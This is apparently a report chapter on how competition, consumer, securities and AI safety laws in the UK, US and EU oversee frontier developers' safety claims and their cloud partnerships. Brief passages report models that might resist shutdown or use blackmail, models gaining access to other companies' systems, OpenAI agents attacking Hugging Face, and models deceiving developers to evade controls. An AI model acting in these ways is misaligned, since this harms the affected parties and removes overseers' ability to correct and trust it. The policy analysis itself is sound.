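An embedded evaluator who saw a developer ignoring a danger would need someone outside the company with the power to act. Several authorities have some of that power, but for different purposes. Competition authorities protect customers and rival companies, while securities law protects people who buy shares. Newer laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a European code of practice, directly address what developers do and say about catastrophic risks. No authority has announced an investigation into whether a cloud provider's money changed a developer's safety claims.

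### The UK's test of material influence

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships as the FTC's staff, but it used merger law, under which it can review a deal only if one company has gained enough control over another. The highest level is a controlling interest, which is full legal control, usually through a majority of votes. A company with de facto control can decide another company's policy, meaning its commercial strategy and market behaviour, without that majority. A company with material influence, the lowest level, can substantially affect the other's policy but can't dictate it.

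According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), an investor without votes or a board seat can still have material influence over a company through supply contracts, loans or its standing in the industry. The CMA may also consider whether the company avoids certain strategies because it expects the investor to object. A cloud provider could affect safety decisions in a similar way if a developer never proposed a long delay because it expected the provider to object.

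The CMA can't review a partnership only because one company has influence over the other. When it examined Anthropic's partnerships, Anthropic also needed UK sales above £70 million, or Anthropic and its partner together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found the partnership too small for UK merger review. Anthropic's UK sales were too low, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies reached a combined share of 25%. The CMA therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. According to its summary, Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and would receive early notice of any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer.

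The CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had consultation rights, but other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also bought computing power from Google and Amazon and sold its models through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, most of it technical, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy.

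The CMA's 2024 review is some of the best evidence that a partner wasn't steering Anthropic, because the CMA could read private documents. But it predates most of Google's investment and Anthropic's current compute commitment with Google. Anthropic would also pass the size test more easily now. Although the threshold rose to £100 million in 2025, Anthropic would reach it if the UK provided about 0.4% of its $35 billion in annual revenue. The CMA would still need a new increase in influence to investigate.

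Microsoft had much more influence over OpenAI. The CMA opened its inquiry after Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but the CMA was too late to review that stage of the relationship and could only ask whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control.

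The CMA judged that Microsoft was influential in Altman's return but did not drive it. It also found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI by supplying its computing power. The CMA gave weight to recent changes that let OpenAI buy more computing power elsewhere.

OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. It later described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its "potential levers". The CMA removed most of the details from the published decision, so outsiders can't tell whether any of this affected safety. But the change in OpenAI's account gives them a reason to be careful when a developer says its partner can't influence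 it.

None of these decisions shows that a developer's safety claims are accurate. In the Microsoft case, the CMA stopped once it found that it lacked jurisdiction, so it didn't rule out competition problems. Even a full clearance would have been little evidence about safety. If Google were to persuade Anthropic to postpone a dangerous model until Google's own model was ready, a competition authority might object, although the delay made the public safer. If Amazon and Google competed fiercely and both wanted Anthropic to release models faster, competition would look healthy, but safety might suffer. A review of control would also miss staff who judged test results too generously without anyone asking them to.

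### What the FTC did after its report

When the FTC published its staff study in January 2025, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented in part, and Andrew Ferguson, who soon became chairman, joined her. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) agreed that the cloud companies played significant roles in shaping AI products. She suggested that the agency might later examine whether contracts between these companies restricted free speech, and noted that some of the firms had made commitments to the Biden administration about AI development. Those commitments were largely about safety, so her concern was nearly the opposite of the critics' fear that partners weaken safety promises.

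The FTC has not announced a case against any of the three partnerships. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), called the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration was emphasising American dominance in AI.

The FTC has continued a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft. In early 2026 it sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The agency is examining whether Microsoft locks customers in through its licensing terms and its bundling of AI with other software. An earlier demand to Microsoft also reflected concerns that investing in OpenAI had led it to drop competing AI projects of its own, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud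 Practices*. If so, the partnership left one fewer company with both the expertise and a commercial reason to expose OpenAI's mistakes.

The FTC also enforces consumer protection law, which is much more relevant to safety claims. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an investigation of leading AI developers and the outside assessor METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Deutscher (2026) reported in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* that the agency was expected to consider whether the companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices.

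Two weeks later the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI without saying more about its aims. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited an Axios report that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also asked for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency could use both sets of documents to compare what a company knew with what it told customers.

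The FTC can treat a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that an investor encouraged the claim, so the standard suits cases of unconscious bias. But consumer law is about products people buy, so it may not cover a developer's reassurance about an unreleased model that only its staff use.

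The agency's independence is also open to question. Ferguson belongs to a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget, seems to care more about American leadership in the industry than about regulation. The medical committee would probably call his position a conflict of obligation.

### What Anthropic told investors

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration document, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or a misleading omission. They usually don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If someone bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 and they fell to $50, that person could claim up to $33 a share, although Anthropic could try to show that something else caused the fall. A company therefore takes a much greater risk by making a false statement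 in a prospectus than in a blog post.

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. NDTV Profit reported that the company said it regularly had to judge whether a model was safe enough to release, and couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would recognise every capability it should restrict.

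Amodei has publicly described similar dangers, including on the day of the listing. Anthropic's public statements differ from the prospectus mainly in how they describe its own safeguards. In the run-up to the listing it advertised the "strongest safeguards", according to City AM's headline, while the prospectus said that they might fail. Both can be true, since a company's safeguards can be better than its rivals' and still be inadequate. But a customer who read only the advertising would get a more reassuring picture than an investor who read the prospectus.

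Anthropic's description of its partners also depended on the audience. In a 2024 statement that the CMA cited, Amazon said the two companies were deepening their "shared commitment" to generative AI. But in its prospectus, Anthropic warned about the same cloud companies as competitors. It also disclosed that checks on who is using Claude vary by sales channel, which could make it harder to keep out malicious users. Cloud providers sell so much of Claude that their checks probably matter a lot, but the press accounts don't identify which channels have weaker checks.

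These warnings reveal less than they seem to, because they protect the company. If one of Anthropic's models caused a catastrophe, the company could tell shareholders that it had warned them. US courts also often dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if the company published specific warnings alongside it. Investors rarely sue a company for overstating its risks, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks.

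Anthropic's warnings are unusually severe, however, and David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the danger was real enough to mention, but it reveals little about how likely the company's leaders think a disaster is.

A warning can also mislead by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit on this ground against Alphabet, which had referred them to warnings about possible security problems after discovering a flaw in its social network, Google+. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could gain access to other companies' systems. They had already done so, but Anthropic had announced this publicly weeks before filing the prospectus.

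A shareholder lawsuit reported in June 2026 alleges that Microsoft misled investors with overly optimistic claims about its Copilot assistant and OpenAI partnership, as Okemwa (2026) wrote in *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*. The allegation is about money, not safety, but the lawsuit might make cloud providers more careful about how they describe AI developers.

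Securities law requires a company to disclose what matters to investors, so a developer may not have to mention a danger to other people that would not affect its share price.

### What the AI safety laws require

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 have similar aims. Most of their duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table compares the three laws with the European code and securities law.

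| Law or code | Outside checks on safety | Misleading safety statements | Must a developer publish its partners' financial ties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors | Banned | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | No, but it must report large owners to the state |
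| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluation, with exceptions | Fines for misleading the European Commission | No |
| US securities law | None | Banned if they matter to investors | Yes, if they matter to investors |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they report serious dangers.

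Neither state requires an audit. Both ask developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, which Latham & Watkins calls "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate" in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A developer could therefore comply by describing a very modest use of outside assessors.

Among these laws' provisions, the ban on misleading statements comes closest to addressing slanted safety claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. California's wording is much the same. Read literally, the ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance.

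However, the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so it is better suited to addressing lies than the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors.

The ban also covers only what a developer says about its own models. If Amazon told customers that Claude was safer than it is, the ban wouldn't apply, although ordinary consumer law might. The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. A single incident must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a false claim about how often a chatbot makes mistakes wouldn't count.

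Incident reporting has a similar limit. Under the Illinois definition, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. California's definition is almost the same. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack under either law.

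Developers can still rewrite their frameworks, but the state laws require them to publish any major change, with a justification, within 30 days. These rules would have allowed Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, because the company published its reasons and the rules do not prevent a company from giving competition as the justification.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. Only the attorney general can enforce these penalties, and the publicity from such a lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

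### Illinois's rules for auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), described Illinois as unique in requiring an independent audit. From 2028 every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year, under these terms:

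- The auditor must be competent, and must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and other material it reasonably needs.
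- The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.
- The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, though it may redact trade secrets and security details.

These terms would exclude an auditor that owned shares in Anthropic, and would let readers see whether any member of the audit team owned them. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The terms do not forbid the auditor from selling other services to the developer, and they do not require a second auditor to repeat any of the work.

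The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so Illinois's attorney general or a court may have to decide whether it covers ties such as METR's free use of developers' models or Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work, but doesn't have to decide whether the developer's models are safe. A company with a weak framework could follow it exactly and receive a good report, although the auditor may recommend improvements to how the company complies.

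Illinois will also collect some information about developers' owners, starting in January 2027. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A developer that is publicly traded or has a publicly traded parent must name only owners of at least 50%. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft. Anthropic is publicly traded, so it would not have to name Amazon or Google, which each own far less than half of it.

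This exemption does little harm in Anthropic's case, because the prospectus discloses both stakes. OpenAI's contracts are harder to see, and the Illinois rule won't change that, because it covers ownership but not compute commitments or revenue shares. The Act also doesn't require the state to publish the owners' names. If the state doesn't publish them, a reader of a developer's safety report may learn that an auditor's employee holds some shares, but nothing about a partner's stake worth billions.

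Whistleblowers could reveal some of these pressures. Illinois protects employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the Act or creating a substantial danger of catastrophe. If a safety researcher saw a message in which a cloud provider pressed for an early launch, the Act would protect the researcher for reporting a dangerous launch, but probably not for reporting the message alone. A salesperson who saw the same message would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

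### The European code and the bills in Congress

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed it. The signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators examine the model itself, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

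The code has two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. Because so few qualified people work outside the companies, the second exception may often apply. When a developer does find an evaluator, it makes the choice itself and explains it to the EU's AI Office. It doesn't have to disclose its investors' interests alongside the results.

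Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), its members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and each would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer be the only ones choosing who examines them.
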